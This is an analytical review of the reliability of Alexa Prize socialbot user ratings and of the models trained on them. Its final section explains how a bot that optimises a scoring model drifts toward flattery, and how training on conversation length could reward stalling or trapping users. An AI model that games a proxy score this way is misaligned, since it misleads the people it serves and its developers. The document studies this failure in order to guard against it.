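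They also report that the best user experience overtook that of 2021 around the time of the final. This is based on a different measure, the highest daily average that any finalist reached within a seven-day period. With five finalists, that is the highest of 35 daily averages, and it tends to be too high by chance. If five equally good bots each received 500 ratings a day, the highest daily average would typically be about 0.14 above their true level. This effect is larger when there are fewer ratings, so a drop in traffic could produce a record even if no bot improved.

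The top seven-day averages are more trustworthy, but the gap between 3.56 in 2021 and 3.50 in 2023 is small. With as many ratings as the 2018 finalists probably had, and day-to-day swings of 0.05, the margin of error would be about 0.06, roughly as large as the gap itself. If users in 2023 were even 0.1 stricter than in 2021, the best bot of 2023 was better than the best bot of 2021.

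## Judging a single conversation by its rating

Averages over thousands of ratings can distinguish two bots. A developer who wants to fix a bot has the harder task of finding the conversations that went wrong, each of which has at most one rating. Liang and colleagues found that this single rating is a poor guide to which of a bot's conversations were good and which were bad.

### Nearly half the ratings were fives

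The researchers took 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films between Gunrock and Alexa users. They picked films because users and experts chosen by Amazon had found those conversations more coherent and varied than conversations on other topics. They thought conversations of more than eight turns had more substance, but anything over ten turns was too long for the language model they planned to train.

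| User's rating | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 404 | 11.2% |
| 3 | 566 | 15.7% |
| 4 | 664 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 1,588 | 44.0% |

The mean is

(386 × 1 + 404 × 2 + 566 × 3 + 664 × 4 + 1,588 × 5) / 3,608 ≈ 3.74,

and the standard deviation is about 1.39.

A 4 is weaker praise than it sounds because so many users gave a 5. It is above the mean, but more users gave a higher rating (44%) than a lower one (38%). A 5 places a conversation in the top 44% but doesn't show where it ranks within that group.

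The selection probably made Gunrock look better than it was, because requiring ten turns excluded everyone who gave up early, and films were a subject the bot handled well. For comparison, no bot averaged more than 3.41 across all of the 2018 semifinals.

Still, another sample showed a similar skew. Fang and colleagues counted a month of ratings for Sounding Board, covering conversations of at least three turns on all topics. With fractional scores rounded down, 40% of the ratings were fives, 37% were threes or fours, and 23% were ones or twos. Both bots won their competitions, and weaker bots probably had a smaller share of fives. The teams that missed the 2017 final averaged 2.81. A bot with that average could have had 40% fives only if its other ratings averaged about 1.35.

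Liang and colleagues compare the skew toward high ratings to reviews on sites such as Amazon, Airbnb and Yelp, where scores are also mostly high. Some of the skew may come from which users choose to give a rating.

### How often experts disagreed with users

Liang and colleagues showed an expert 50 randomly chosen conversations that users had rated 5. The expert gave 27 of them (54%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points) a 4 or less.

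This result alone doesn't show that users were too generous. Anyone who disagrees with a 5 has to rate the conversation lower, and the researchers report no matching test on conversations rated 1, where any disagreement would have to be higher. They also don't say how many of the 27 got a 4, which would be a mild disagreement.

Some ratings of 5 are hard to explain from the transcript. One user wanted to talk about all the Harry Potter films. Gunrock misheard, asked for the title again, and replied that it didn't know any films by that name. It switched to superhero films, and when the user answered "super man", it asked for the title once more. The user said "stop i gotta go" and gave the conversation a 5. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* reports that Heriot-Watt's team also saw clearly bad conversations with good ratings, and the reverse.

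Scores from two people can differ just because one of them is stricter. To avoid this problem, Liang and colleagues had two researchers compare conversations in pairs. For each pair, the researchers imagined themselves as the user and decided which conversation would make them more likely to come back. They could also answer "cannot tell", and the team discarded those pairs. The more senior researcher had worked on an Alexa Prize team for over a year and had paid particular attention to ratings.

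The two experts agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less with the users. Across 403 pairs of conversations, they preferred the one with the lower user rating about a third of the time, and how often they did so depended heavily on the gap between the two ratings.

| Gap between the two ratings | Experts preferred the lower-rated conversation | Equivalent share of coin tosses |
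|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 45.0% | 90% |
| 2 points | 38.3% | 77% |
| 3 points | 22.0% | 44% |
| 4 points | 15.7% | 31% |

The last column helps interpret the others. If ratings were unrelated to the experts' preferences, the two would conflict in half of all pairs. A conflict rate of 45% would result if coin tosses decided 90% of the pairs and the ratings agreed with the experts on the remaining 10%.

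So a one-point gap is almost no help in predicting which conversation an expert would prefer, and it may be no help at all. If the team drew its pairs evenly from the whole sample and left out ties, about 155 of them were one point apart. The 45% would then have a margin of error of eight percentage points, which is wide enough to include 50%.

A four-point gap between two ratings is much more informative than a smaller one, but even then the experts disagreed with the users about which conversation was better in about one pair in six. A developer can expect most conversations rated one to be bad and most rated five to be good, but ratings would be of very little use for separating the threes from the fours.

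The test was demanding because every conversation had the same bot, subject and length. Conversations picked from the whole competition would differ more in quality, so a one-point gap between two ratings would probably be somewhat better evidence of a difference in quality.

Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, found low agreement between users' ratings and an expert's in another season and with another bot. They took 100 conversations from the 2020 competition, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5, all with at least three turns. One of them, who had more than three years of experience in dialogue research, then rated the same conversations. Although the bot was their own team's, the expert gave lower ratings than users had, with 36 ones, 20 twos, 13 threes, 28 fours and 3 fives. At least 17 of the 20 conversations that users had rated 5 therefore got a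 lower rating from the expert.

Cohen's kappa between the expert's and the users' ratings was 0.13. This corresponds to about 30 exact matches, compared with 20 expected by chance because the users' ratings were evenly spread. When Finch and Choi grouped the ratings as low (1 or 2) or high (3 to 5), kappa rose to 0.22. The full table of low and high ratings can be calculated from this kappa and the totals.

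| | Expert rated it low | Expert rated it high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User rated it low | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| User rated it high | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The expert and the users agreed on 60 conversations, compared with about 49 expected by chance. The expert gave low ratings to 28 conversations that users had rated high, and high ratings to 12 that users had rated low. The expert's strictness explains only part of this disagreement, because an expert who was simply stricter would have rated 16 of the users' high-rated conversations low and left all the low ones unchanged.

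The expert also scored the conversations on qualities such as how informative the bot was. Conversations that users had rated 1 averaged 2.95 on this scale and those rated 5 averaged 4.10, but the averages did not rise steadily in between. Those rated 2 averaged 3.95, and those rated 3 averaged 2.50. Each group had 20 conversations, so these averages are rough, but they fit the results of the paired test, where conversations from opposite ends of the user rating scale were much easier to tell apart than those with neighbouring ratings.

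### Whether the user was wrong

An expert's rating of a conversation isn't necessarily more accurate than the user's, because the expert didn't take part in it. Finch and Choi argue that when the goal is a natural social exchange, only the user can say whether it succeeded, and that outsiders can at best project their own opinions onto the user.

An expert reading a transcript doesn't hear the voice or the pauses, and can't know what the user was hoping for. The transcript doesn't show why one user gave Gunrock a 5 after a confused exchange about Harry Potter. The user may have found the confusion funny, liked the bot from an earlier chat, wanted to be kind to the students who built it, or answered without thinking.

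Venkatesh and colleagues found that users don't necessarily agree with each other either. One user might give 5 stars because the bot was humorous while another thinks it ignorant, without either being wrong.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, tested how closely outside readers' ratings of a conversation match the participant's own. They used 1,920 existing dialogues in which people had role-played an emotional situation with one of four chatbots for six turns and then rated the dialogue. Crowd workers, three for each task, read and rated the same dialogues. The correlation between their ratings and the participants' was 0.32.

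The readers barely agreed with each other, so this result supports Finch and Choi less than it seems to. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance, was between 0.05 and 0.11. Much of their disagreement with the participant must therefore come from differences among the readers.

Svikhnushina and Pu also had a language model, GPT-4, rate the dialogues from detailed instructions. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, so the text contained more evidence of how the participants felt than the human readers had picked up. Low agreement between one reader and a user therefore doesn't prove that the user's impression can't be recovered from the text. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in participants' ratings. The participants were also paid to play a part, so the correlation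 could be quite different for Alexa users at home.

Reliability also seems to depend on which quality is being judged. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 crowd judgements of 200 conversations about film recommendations. After they combined several people's answers, judgements of accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction were moderately reliable, but judgements of rapport and of how human the system seemed were much less so. Scores for many of the 18 qualities also rose and fell together, as if readers had formed one general impression and repeated it under each heading. Amazon asked users whether they wanted to talk to the socialbot again. That probably depends largely on rapport, so outsiders may judge it least reliably.

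High agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right. The two researchers in Liang and colleagues' study came from the same field and may have shared its tastes. Outsiders can also agree with each other because they are missing the same information, as happened in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out computer tasks for simulated users. Two people rated 990 results from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed better with those of an automated outside judge than with those of the simulated user. Yet the simulated user's rating was the better guide to whether the agent had succeeded, because only the simulated user had the full description of what it needed.

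Whether to prefer the user's judgement or the expert's depends on what the developer wants to know. Gunrock's failure to recognise Harry Potter is worth fixing whatever the user thought, and a careful reader is more useful than a rating for finding such faults. The user's 5 is more direct evidence of whether the user enjoyed the conversation, since the expert's lower score is a guess about that.

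### Conversation length across bots and within one bot

Conversation length seems a natural check on ratings, since people who enjoy a chat should stay longer, but the published results seem to conflict. Venkatesh and colleagues compared the 2017 bots and found a correlation of 0.81 between a bot's median conversation time and its user rating. Heriot-Watt's team compared conversations with its own bot in the same competition, found a correlation of 0.11 between length and rating, and concluded that the two were unrelated. Fang and colleagues found 0.14 for Sounding Board.

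Both results can be right, because one compares bots and the other compares conversations. Individual ratings differ mostly because of the user and the particular chat, and very little because of the bot.

Suppose the bots' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.25, and single ratings have one of 1.5. The 1.5 is the measured figure for 2017. The 0.25 is an assumption, but a reasonable one: with three finalists averaging 3.31 and twelve other teams averaging 2.81, the standard deviation of the bots' averages must have been at least 0.20. The bot then accounts for

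0.25² / 1.5² = 0.0625 / 2.25 ≈ 2.8%

of the variance in a single rating. The other 97% comes from everything else.

The average of 10,000 ratings for a bot has a standard error of 1.5 / √10,000 = 0.015, much smaller than the 0.25 that separates a typical bot from the mean. Differences between users almost cancel out, so nearly all the remaining variation is between bots. Taking the median length of thousands of conversations has the same effect. A correlation between average ratings and median lengths is therefore a correlation between properties of bots.

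One can also work backwards and ask what correlation to expect if all the bots' conversations went into one pool. Suppose that bots account for 2.8% of the variance in length as well, that the correlation across bots is 0.81, and that the correlation within each bot is 0.11. The pooled correlation is then

(0.81 × 0.028) + (0.11 × 0.972) ≈ 0.13.

Even a perfect correlation across bots would raise the correlation across single conversations to only about 0.135, so a pattern that is strong among bots can be very weak among single conversations.

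Averaging by bot strengthened the correlation because the bots differed in ways that affected length and rating together. If the pooled conversations were instead shuffled into random groups of 10,000, the expected correlation between the groups' average lengths and average ratings would still be about 0.13. A bot that understands people and has plenty to talk about probably keeps them longer and pleases them more.

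If the 0.81 correlation comes from one pair of figures for each of the fifteen bots, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.93. The correlation also doesn't show that a team could raise its rating by drawing out its conversations, since a more reliable bot would have both longer conversations and higher ratings.

Svikhnushina and Pu's data show a similar jump. The correlation between readers' and participants' scores was 0.32 for single dialogues but 0.97 for averages by chatbot. The higher figure is somewhat misleading because the readers' scores clearly separated just one chatbot from the others, and one very different chatbot can produce a correlation near 1 even if readers ranked the rest in the wrong order. A correlation based only on rank order was 0.61, which could have been chance with so few averages to compare.

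### Why length says little about one conversation

How long a conversation with a given bot lasts depends partly on things unrelated to quality, such as whether the user has to leave for dinner. Heriot-Watt's team noted that misunderstandings, corrections and speech recognition errors can also make a conversation longer without making it engaging. Venkatesh and colleagues read a random sample of conversations from all the bots and judged this effect negligible. It may matter more when comparing conversations with the same bot, because there are no large differences between bots to outweigh it.

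The relationship between a conversation's length and its rating may also be curved. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* reports that the ratings of Stanford's 2020 bot rose with the number of turns and then fell. The team suggested that its bot had limited material, so users who stayed long enough stopped hearing anything new. Correlation measures only the straight-line part of a relationship. For example, ratings of 2, 4 and 2 after 5, 15 and 25 turns have zero correlation with length, even though they depend on it.

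When Fang and colleagues grouped Sounding Board's conversations by number of turns, the average rating of each group rose with length. But ratings varied so widely within each group that a single conversation's length was little help in predicting its rating. The correlation between length and rating was 0.14, so length accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

Fang and colleagues then looked for differences in ratings that conversation length does not explain. Among conversations of 36 to 50 turns, they compared those rated 5 with those rated 1 or 2. Both groups had about four topics per conversation on which the user seemed engaged. These made up 62.5% of all topics in the high-rated conversations but only 28.6% in the low-rated ones. That works out to roughly seven topics in a high-rated conversation and fourteen in a low-rated one, so the bot raised many more topics that did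 not interest the user in the low-rated conversations.

Counting events in a conversation can hide how they relate to the rating, because longer conversations have more of everything. In Heriot-Watt's data, conversation length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns in which users praised the bot and 0.49 with the number in which they criticised it. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* uses percentages to avoid this problem. The number of turns in which a Sounding Board user showed no interest in the content had a correlation of 0.03 with the rating, but the percentage of such turns had a correlation of −0.17. The percentage of turns in which the user went along with the conversation without complaint had the strongest positive correlation with the rating, at 0.24, but it accounts for only 6% of the variation in ratings.

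*Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021), a study of Santa Cruz's bot Athena, shows that user ratings are hard to predict from the conversation. Its best model of ratings explained 13.6% of their variance, while its best model of conversation length explained 86.5%. Being easier to predict doesn't make length a better measure of enjoyment. Many features of a conversation accumulate as it goes on, so a model can estimate its length without any information about whether the user enjoyed it.

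### One rating for many topics

On average, rated conversations with Sounding Board had 22 user turns and covered about eight topics. A user might love the first topic, put up with the next three and leave during the fifth, but would give a single rating for the whole conversation. That rating could reflect the best moment, the last one, or a rough average, and users probably differ in how they choose it.

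*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* describes a test of whether a conversation's rating reflects the quality of its parts. The test used 250 pairs of segments, with the two segments in each pair taken from different conversations but similar in length and on the same topic. For each pair, five crowd workers judged which segment the user would have rated higher. If ratings reflected the quality of the parts, the workers should usually have picked the segment from the higher-rated conversation. The correlation between the difference in ratings and the workers' votes was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

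This may be partly because the workers were guessing at someone else's enjoyment from a fragment. But even if every worker guessed perfectly, a rating would be a crude label for segments, because good and bad segments of the same conversation get the same number. A team that blamed every topic in a one-star conversation for the low rating would be wrong about several that had gone well.

Asking for a rating after each topic would give more detailed information, but it would interrupt the chat. It is easier to use what users say during the conversation. Heriot-Watt's team searched its transcripts for remarks such as "that's pretty cool" and "interesting fact", which follow a particular reply and so show what the user liked. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Shalyminov, 2020) describes how the team also used lists of hand-picked phrases to exclude feelings that were not about the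 bot, since a user who says that something is sad may mean the news. The correlation with the final rating was only 0.11 for the number of positive remarks and 0.04 for the number of negative ones, so a user can evidently enjoy several replies and still give the whole conversation a low rating.

### Tied scores

Even a rating that accurately reflects the user's opinion may be too coarse to capture the differences they see between bots. Participants in Venkatesh and colleagues' five user studies could rank bots they had given the same score.

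Ties are common when so many ratings are fives. If someone picks two conversations at random from Liang and colleagues' sample, the chance that they have the same rating is the sum of the squared shares:

0.107² + 0.112² + 0.157² + 0.184² + 0.440² ≈ 0.28.

In 28% of pairs, both conversations have the same rating, so the ratings can't rank them. Both have a 5 in about two-thirds of these ties. Amazon accepted answers such as "four and a half", which separates some conversations lower on the scale, but a user who has already given a 5 can't rate a later, better conversation any higher.

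Averaging many ratings reduces the noise from moods and personal standards, but it does not remove the effect of the five-star maximum. Suppose a new version of Gunrock deserved one more star from every user in the sample. The 56% who had given 4 or less could raise their rating by one, but the 44% who had given 5 could only give 5 again. The mean would rise from 3.74 to 4.30, a gain of 0.56 instead of a full star.

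## Training a bot or a scoring model on ratings

Ratings that are too noisy to judge a single conversation by can still be useful training data, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. A scoring model learns to estimate the rating a conversation would get, even when the user gave none. A response ranker learns to choose the bot's next reply from several candidates. But errors that most users share do not cancel out, so the software learns those too.

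### One rating for every reply

A ranker has to learn which replies were good, but users rated whole conversations, which averaged 12 turns in 2017. The usual shortcut is to give every reply its conversation's rating.

Suppose a conversation rated 5 has nine good replies and three bad ones, and a conversation rated 1 has four good replies and eight bad ones. The shortcut labels all twelve replies in the first good and all twelve in the second bad, so 7 of the 24 labels are wrong. A ranker can still learn from these labels, because good replies are more common in the first conversation. But even a perfect judge of replies would agree with only 17 of the 24 labels, or 71%.

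*An Ensemble Model with Ranking for Social Dialogue* (Papaioannou, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2017) describes how Heriot-Watt University's team used conversation ratings to train a ranker for its bot Alana. The ranker chose among replies proposed by the bot's several components. The team first trained it on film dialogue, Twitter posts and another chatbot's logs, but it only learned to prefer replies that resembled those sources. The team then retrained it on 60,000 examples from Alana's own conversations, treating replies from conversations rated 4 or 5 as good and replies from those rated 1 or 2 as bad.

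The ranker's predictions matched the labels on 69.4% of another 7,000 examples. Liang and colleagues cite this as the accuracy for whole conversations and call it far from usable, but the figure is for single replies, with labels inherited from their conversations. If the labels were as unreliable as in the example above, 69.4% would be close to the highest accuracy possible.

It could also be no better than guessing. Of the Gunrock conversations with a clearly good or bad rating that Liang and colleagues studied, 74% were rated good, so a program that always answered "good" would be right that often. Alana had lower ratings than Gunrock, so its examples were probably more evenly divided, but Papaioannou and colleagues do not report the proportions.

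A test with users avoids the problem of inherited labels. Papaioannou and colleagues compared their trained ranker with a hand-written formula that rewarded replies for asking questions or mentioning the same names as the user. The ranker received an average rating of 3.28 over 272 conversations, and the formula received 3.26 over 191. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference of 0.02 has a margin of error of 0.28, so the test doesn't show whether the ranker helped, although the paper concludes that training on ratings can continuously improve a bot. The MILA team's three randomised tests were also inconclusive about whether training on ratings worked better than training in simulated conversations.

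### Ratings or length as the training signal

Heriot-Watt's team later considered training on conversation length instead of ratings. This would roughly double the amount of training data, since every conversation has a length but not every one was rated. For *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, the team built two training sets of 500,000 examples each. One took good replies from highly rated conversations and bad replies from poorly rated ones. The other took good replies from long conversations and bad replies from short ones. Both sets left out conversations in the middle of the range.

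The team trained the same neural network on each set. The network received a possible reply and the most recent turns of the conversation, and gave the reply a score between 0 and 1. To test it, the team collected 24,982 replies that users had praised, paired each with a random reply from elsewhere in the data, and checked how often the network scored the praised reply higher. Guessing would give a precision of 0.5.

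| Ranker | Trained on ratings | Trained on length |
|---|---|---|
| New neural network | 0.847 | 0.824 |
| Simpler linear model | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| Hand-written formula, no training | 0.478 | 0.478 |

With equal data, both models did better when trained on ratings than on length. For the neural network, the advantage was 0.023, which is too large to come from the choice of test replies, although repeating the training might change it somewhat. When the team trained the network on up to a million examples labelled by length, its precision reached 0.87. The team concluded that developers no longer need expensive ratings.

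This conclusion depends on whether picking out praised replies is a good test of a ranker. Praise correlated much more strongly with a conversation's length (0.67) than with its rating (0.11), so the test may have favoured the ranker trained on length.

The correlation of 0.67 doesn't prove this by itself. Suppose a long conversation has 40 turns, four of them praised, and a short one has 10 turns, one of them praised. The long conversation supplies 80% of the praised turns but also 80% of all turns, so randomly chosen replies come from it just as often. A ranker that could recognise long conversations would gain nothing. If users praised nine turns in the long conversation instead of four, it would supply 90% of the praised turns but still only 80% of the random ones, and recognising long conversations would help the ranker on the test.

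Evidence from Athena, the Santa Cruz bot, suggests that the test probably favoured length to some extent. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* measured compliments as a share of what the user said, so that longer conversations would not automatically score higher, but that share still strongly predicted length. This makes the ratings-trained ranker's win with equal data more impressive and the later win for length less impressive.

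The randomly chosen replies are a more serious weakness. A working ranker has to choose between replies that all respond to the same remark, while a random reply usually has nothing to do with it. Yet the hand-written formula, which rewarded relevance, did no better than guessing, so the trained rankers may have learned which kinds of reply users praise rather than which are relevant. Remarks such as "interesting fact" and "you're funny" counted as praise. Alana had a component that supplied facts and jokes, and the rankers received the name of the component behind each reply. A ranker could therefore do well by preferring a fun fact to almost any other reply, whether or not it suited the conversation.

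Comparing each praised reply with another from the same component would test this explanation. It is better, though, to collect judgements of replies directly. For the 2023 competition, Amazon showed annotators several possible replies to the same turn and asked them to mark every suitable one. Johnston and colleagues report that a ranker trained on these labels significantly outperformed rankers trained on existing datasets. This method avoids labelling a reply by the rating of its whole conversation or comparing it with a random one, but it requires paid annotators and records their opinions instead of the users'.

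### Predicting the rating of a whole conversation

A scoring model predicts one rating for the whole conversation, so there is no need to divide the rating among replies. Three groups tried this on large sets of socialbot conversations.

Amazon's first attempt to predict ratings used about 60,000 conversations from 2017. Venkatesh and colleagues gave their models the words spoken, the overlap between each user remark and the bot's reply, the number of turns, the duration and the bot's response time. The best model combined many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.35 and had a typical error of 1.34 points.

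Venkatesh and colleagues compared the model's error with that of random guessing, which was 2.21 points. Predicting the average rating every time is a harder baseline to beat. Its error equals the ratings' standard deviation, which was 1.5 across the competition and probably about 1.43 in this sample, judging by the model's error and correlation. The model's error was only about 6% to 11% lower than that baseline's.

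In 2021, the Santa Cruz team trained a language model on its own bot's conversations. The third group was Le, Dai and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, who wrote *Improving Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation with a Causal Inference Model* (2023).

| Best model | Conversations | Correlation with user ratings | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues: decision trees | 60,000 | 0.35 | 12% |
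| *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*: language model | 32,000 | 0.37 | 14% |
| Le and colleagues: model based on signs of dissatisfaction | 128,000 | 0.34 | 12% |

The models used very different methods, but their correlations were almost the same. The samples differed, so this may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the ratings limit how well any model can do. If a share *q* of the variance in ratings depends on what was said, and the rest on things like the user's mood, no model that has only the transcript can exceed a correlation of √*q*. If *q* is a quarter, the limit is 0.5. Nobody knows *q* for socialbots, because no two users had the same conversation.

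The Santa Cruz team decided its model was too inaccurate to supply ratings for unrated conversations. In a pilot, the team also tried the easier task of separating conversations rated 5 from those rated 1 or 2, but its models barely beat the baseline.

### Signs of dissatisfaction

Le and colleagues based their model on what users said when something went wrong. They trained a classifier on 8,000 labelled remarks to recognise reactions such as boredom, criticism, insults, requests to change the subject, and complaints that the bot had repeated or contradicted itself. It was right more than 95% of the time. The scoring model combined the classifier's output with other measures, including the emotion in the user's voice and the relevance of the bot's replies.

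The model then used one prediction formula for the 30% of conversations that contained at least one of the listed signs and another for the remaining 70%. This division was crude because the list also included compliments. A conversation in which the user said "That's really interesting" could be grouped with one full of insults.

For single conversations, the correlation with users' ratings was 0.34, compared with 0.22 for a model that had only the text. It rose to 0.46 for daily averages and 0.68 for seven-day averages. The seven-day figure is less certain than it looks because each average shares six days of ratings with the next, so a year of data contains only about 52 separate weeks. A trend over the season could also raise the correlation.

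The model separated conversations rated 3 or more from the rest with 67.8% accuracy. In the Gunrock sample, always answering "3 or more" would have been right 78% of the time. The conversations in this test may have been more evenly split between the two groups, since the text-only model scored 54.1%, but Le and colleagues do not report the proportions.

They also estimated that signs of dissatisfaction lowered a conversation's rating by 0.78 points on average. They call this a causal effect, which requires that the model's measurements include everything that influences both the signs and the rating, and that is unlikely. For example, a user in a bad mood may insult a good bot and give it a low rating. Even when the bot is at fault, the complaint is usually a symptom of the problem, so stopping the user from complaining would not recover the 0.78 points.

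A scoring model can give useful warnings without identifying what causes low ratings. Le and colleagues suggest that a bot could run the model during a conversation and change the subject when the predicted rating falls. To prepare the model for this use, they cut poorly rated conversations off after a remark that showed dissatisfaction and added the shortened versions to the training data. Amazon gave the 2023 teams a classifier that detects the same kinds of remark.

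### Cleaning the ratings

Liang and colleagues tried to remove the noise from the ratings before relying on them. They used the 3,608 film conversations with Gunrock and trained a model in three stages. To test it, they had it predict which conversation two experts had preferred in each of a set of pairs.

In the first stage, the model learned what a normal conversation looks like, without using any ratings. The researchers made two altered copies of every conversation. In one they replaced a user's remark with a random remark from another conversation, and in the other they did the same to a bot's remark. The model, built on the language model BERT, learned to tell the originals from the altered copies. It also learned to represent each conversation as a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar lists.

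The second stage smoothed the ratings by replacing each one with the average rating of the 50 most similar conversations. A 5 from a generous user would become 3.2 if the similar conversations averaged 3.2. Chance would typically move an average of 50 ratings by only about 0.2. The model then learned to predict which of two conversations had the higher smoothed rating. This works only if conversations that are similar by the model's measure also give users similar experiences.

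In the third stage, the researchers removed ratings that made the predictions worse. They measured each rating's contribution with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. The value of a rated conversation *i* is the average change in performance when *i* joins a group of other conversations, over all the groups it could join:

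*s*ᵢ = (1 / *N*) × Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*N* − 1, |*S*|).

Here *N* is the number of rated conversations, *S* is any group that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is its size. C(*N* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such groups of that size, so every group size counts equally. The performance *v* measures how strongly the ratings in a group favour the conversation the experts preferred.

Suppose there are only two rated conversations, X and Y. Performance is 0 with neither, 0.6 with X alone, −0.2 with Y alone and 0.2 with both. Adding X raises performance by 0.6 if X comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.5. Adding Y lowers performance by 0.2 if Y comes first and by 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is −0.3. The researchers would keep X and remove Y.

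With thousands of conversations, there are far too many groups to try, so the researchers replaced the full model with a simpler one that predicts a conversation's rating from its nearest neighbours. That model allows an exact shortcut, and the calculation took less than five seconds. They used 200 of the expert-judged pairs to find the harmful ratings, retrained the model on the remaining ratings, and kept 203 pairs for the final test.

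| Training method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Original ratings, compared in pairs | 73.0% |
| Original ratings plus the 200 expert pairs | 74.9% |
| First stage only | 62.0% |
| Second and third stages | 76.4% |
| First and third stages | 78.8% |
| First and second stages | 83.7% |
| All three stages | 89.2% |

Even the model trained on the original ratings agreed with the experts 73% of the time, while the ratings themselves agreed with them on only about two-thirds of pairs. The difference is within the margin of error, but one would expect it if random errors in the ratings partly cancelled out during training.

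The first two stages account for most of the improvement. Adding the third raised agreement from 83.7% to 89.2%, only 11 more pairs out of 203, so its benefit is less certain. In the table, 200 expert judgements also appear more useful for finding bad ratings than as extra training examples.

The 89.2% figure measures agreement with experts, who often disagreed with users. The third stage keeps ratings that help predict the experts' preferences and removes those that conflict with them. One rating it identified as noise was the 5 that a user gave after Gunrock failed to recognise Harry Potter. If that user enjoyed the confusion, the method discarded an accurate rating. The same two experts supplied the pairs for both the cleaning and the test, so the model may have learned preferences that other experts don't share.

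The method can therefore extend a few hundred expert judgements to thousands of conversations with little extra effort. A developer could use it to look for faults, but Liang and colleagues did not test whether the cleaned model better predicted new users' ratings.

### Predicting a complaint before it happens

A complaint is more informative than a final rating because it usually comes straight after the reply that caused it. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) used complaints to train a model for Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's 2020 bot. They studied the part that used GPT-2, a small language model, to chat about daily life and feelings.

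The researchers collected 393,841 examples, each made up of the conversation so far, the bot's next remark and the user's answer. One of them labelled 3,240 user remarks by hand, and software labelled the rest by comparing them with the most similar hand-labelled ones. About 11.6% of answers showed dissatisfaction, such as asking what the bot meant, objecting to a personal question or asking to stop. The researchers then trained a model to predict, before the user answered, how likely the answer was to show dissatisfaction.

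The predictions correlated at 0.30 with the software's labels and at 0.28 with labels that people gave to a smaller sample, so more accurate labels would probably not have helped much. Prediction is difficult because users react unpredictably. The researchers found errors in 53 of 100 randomly chosen bot remarks, but only 8 of those errors brought an immediate complaint. If a bot learned only from complaints, most of its errors would count as successes. Some users patiently explained to the bot what it had got wrong.

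Complaints can also come too late to show which remark caused them. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to criticise the bot or leave after its next error, and more likely to say something offensive even after a good reply. The model had mainly learned to recognise unhappy users. In a sample of 100 examples, its predictions were higher when the user had already complained, but had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the bot's new remark contained an error.

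That is less of a problem when the model chooses between replies, because every possible reply follows the same conversation with the same user. See and Manning tested this on 270 conversations in which the user had spoken clearly and had not already complained. The language model generated 20 possible replies for each conversation. An expert compared the reply that the predictor scored as least likely to cause dissatisfaction with one picked at random from the other 19. The expert preferred the predictor's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest.

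This is modest evidence that the predictor helps. See and Manning report a probability of 0.03 that chance alone would produce such a result, but that matches a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test gives about 0.06. A random reply was also a weak baseline, because Chirpy Cardinal already chose replies by a rule, usually taking the longest one that contained a question. According to the Stanford AI Lab's account of the work, the team had not yet built the predictor into the bot.

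### When the rating becomes the target

An imprecise scoring model can still be useful for measuring conversations. But once a bot chooses replies to raise the score, it will also favour replies that score well for reasons other than quality.

Suppose a model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the quality of a reply and 0.5 with how flattering it is. A bot writes 20 replies and picks the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, that score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and flattery rise linearly with score, the chosen reply will on average be 0.3 × 1.87 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.5 × 1.87 ≈ 0.93 in flattery. The gain in score is more than three times the gain in quality, and picking replies this way increases flattery more than quality.

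Questions such as "Did you have fun?" led to fewer complaints than "What happened?", and See and Manning's predictor captured this pattern closely. As a side effect, a bot designed only to avoid complaints might ask whether the user had fun after every story, including sad ones.

A target based on the next answer can also miss problems that build up slowly. Chirpy Cardinal's team made the bot ask a question on almost every turn because users didn't know what to say otherwise. Each question helped at that moment, but Stanford AI Lab reports that users complained about being asked too many. When the team tried asking fewer questions, users took more control of the conversation.

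Conversation length is a risky training target because a bot can lengthen a conversation by misunderstanding the user or by making it hard to leave. The ranker trained on length did not necessarily do either, but its training signal would not have discouraged these behaviors.

Ratings can also mislead developers who use them to choose training data. For the 2023 competition, Amazon updated a language model it offered to teams by training it on socialbot conversations from 2021. Johnston and colleagues report that Amazon first filtered these conversations by rating, length and duration. Cheerful users give higher ratings, so such a filter selects for cheerful users as well as good replies. The model is then trained on fewer conversations with people who are bored, upset or hard to please. Selecting the best-rated conversations separately for users in different moods would reduce this bias.

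Students also optimised for ratings when they designed their bots by hand. Heriot-Watt's 2017 bot, Alana, gave its quiz game top priority, followed by its store of facts, jokes and stories. Users may well have enjoyed these, but a string of quiz questions does little to advance open conversation. The team later removed the quiz turns from its training data because they were not natural social interaction.

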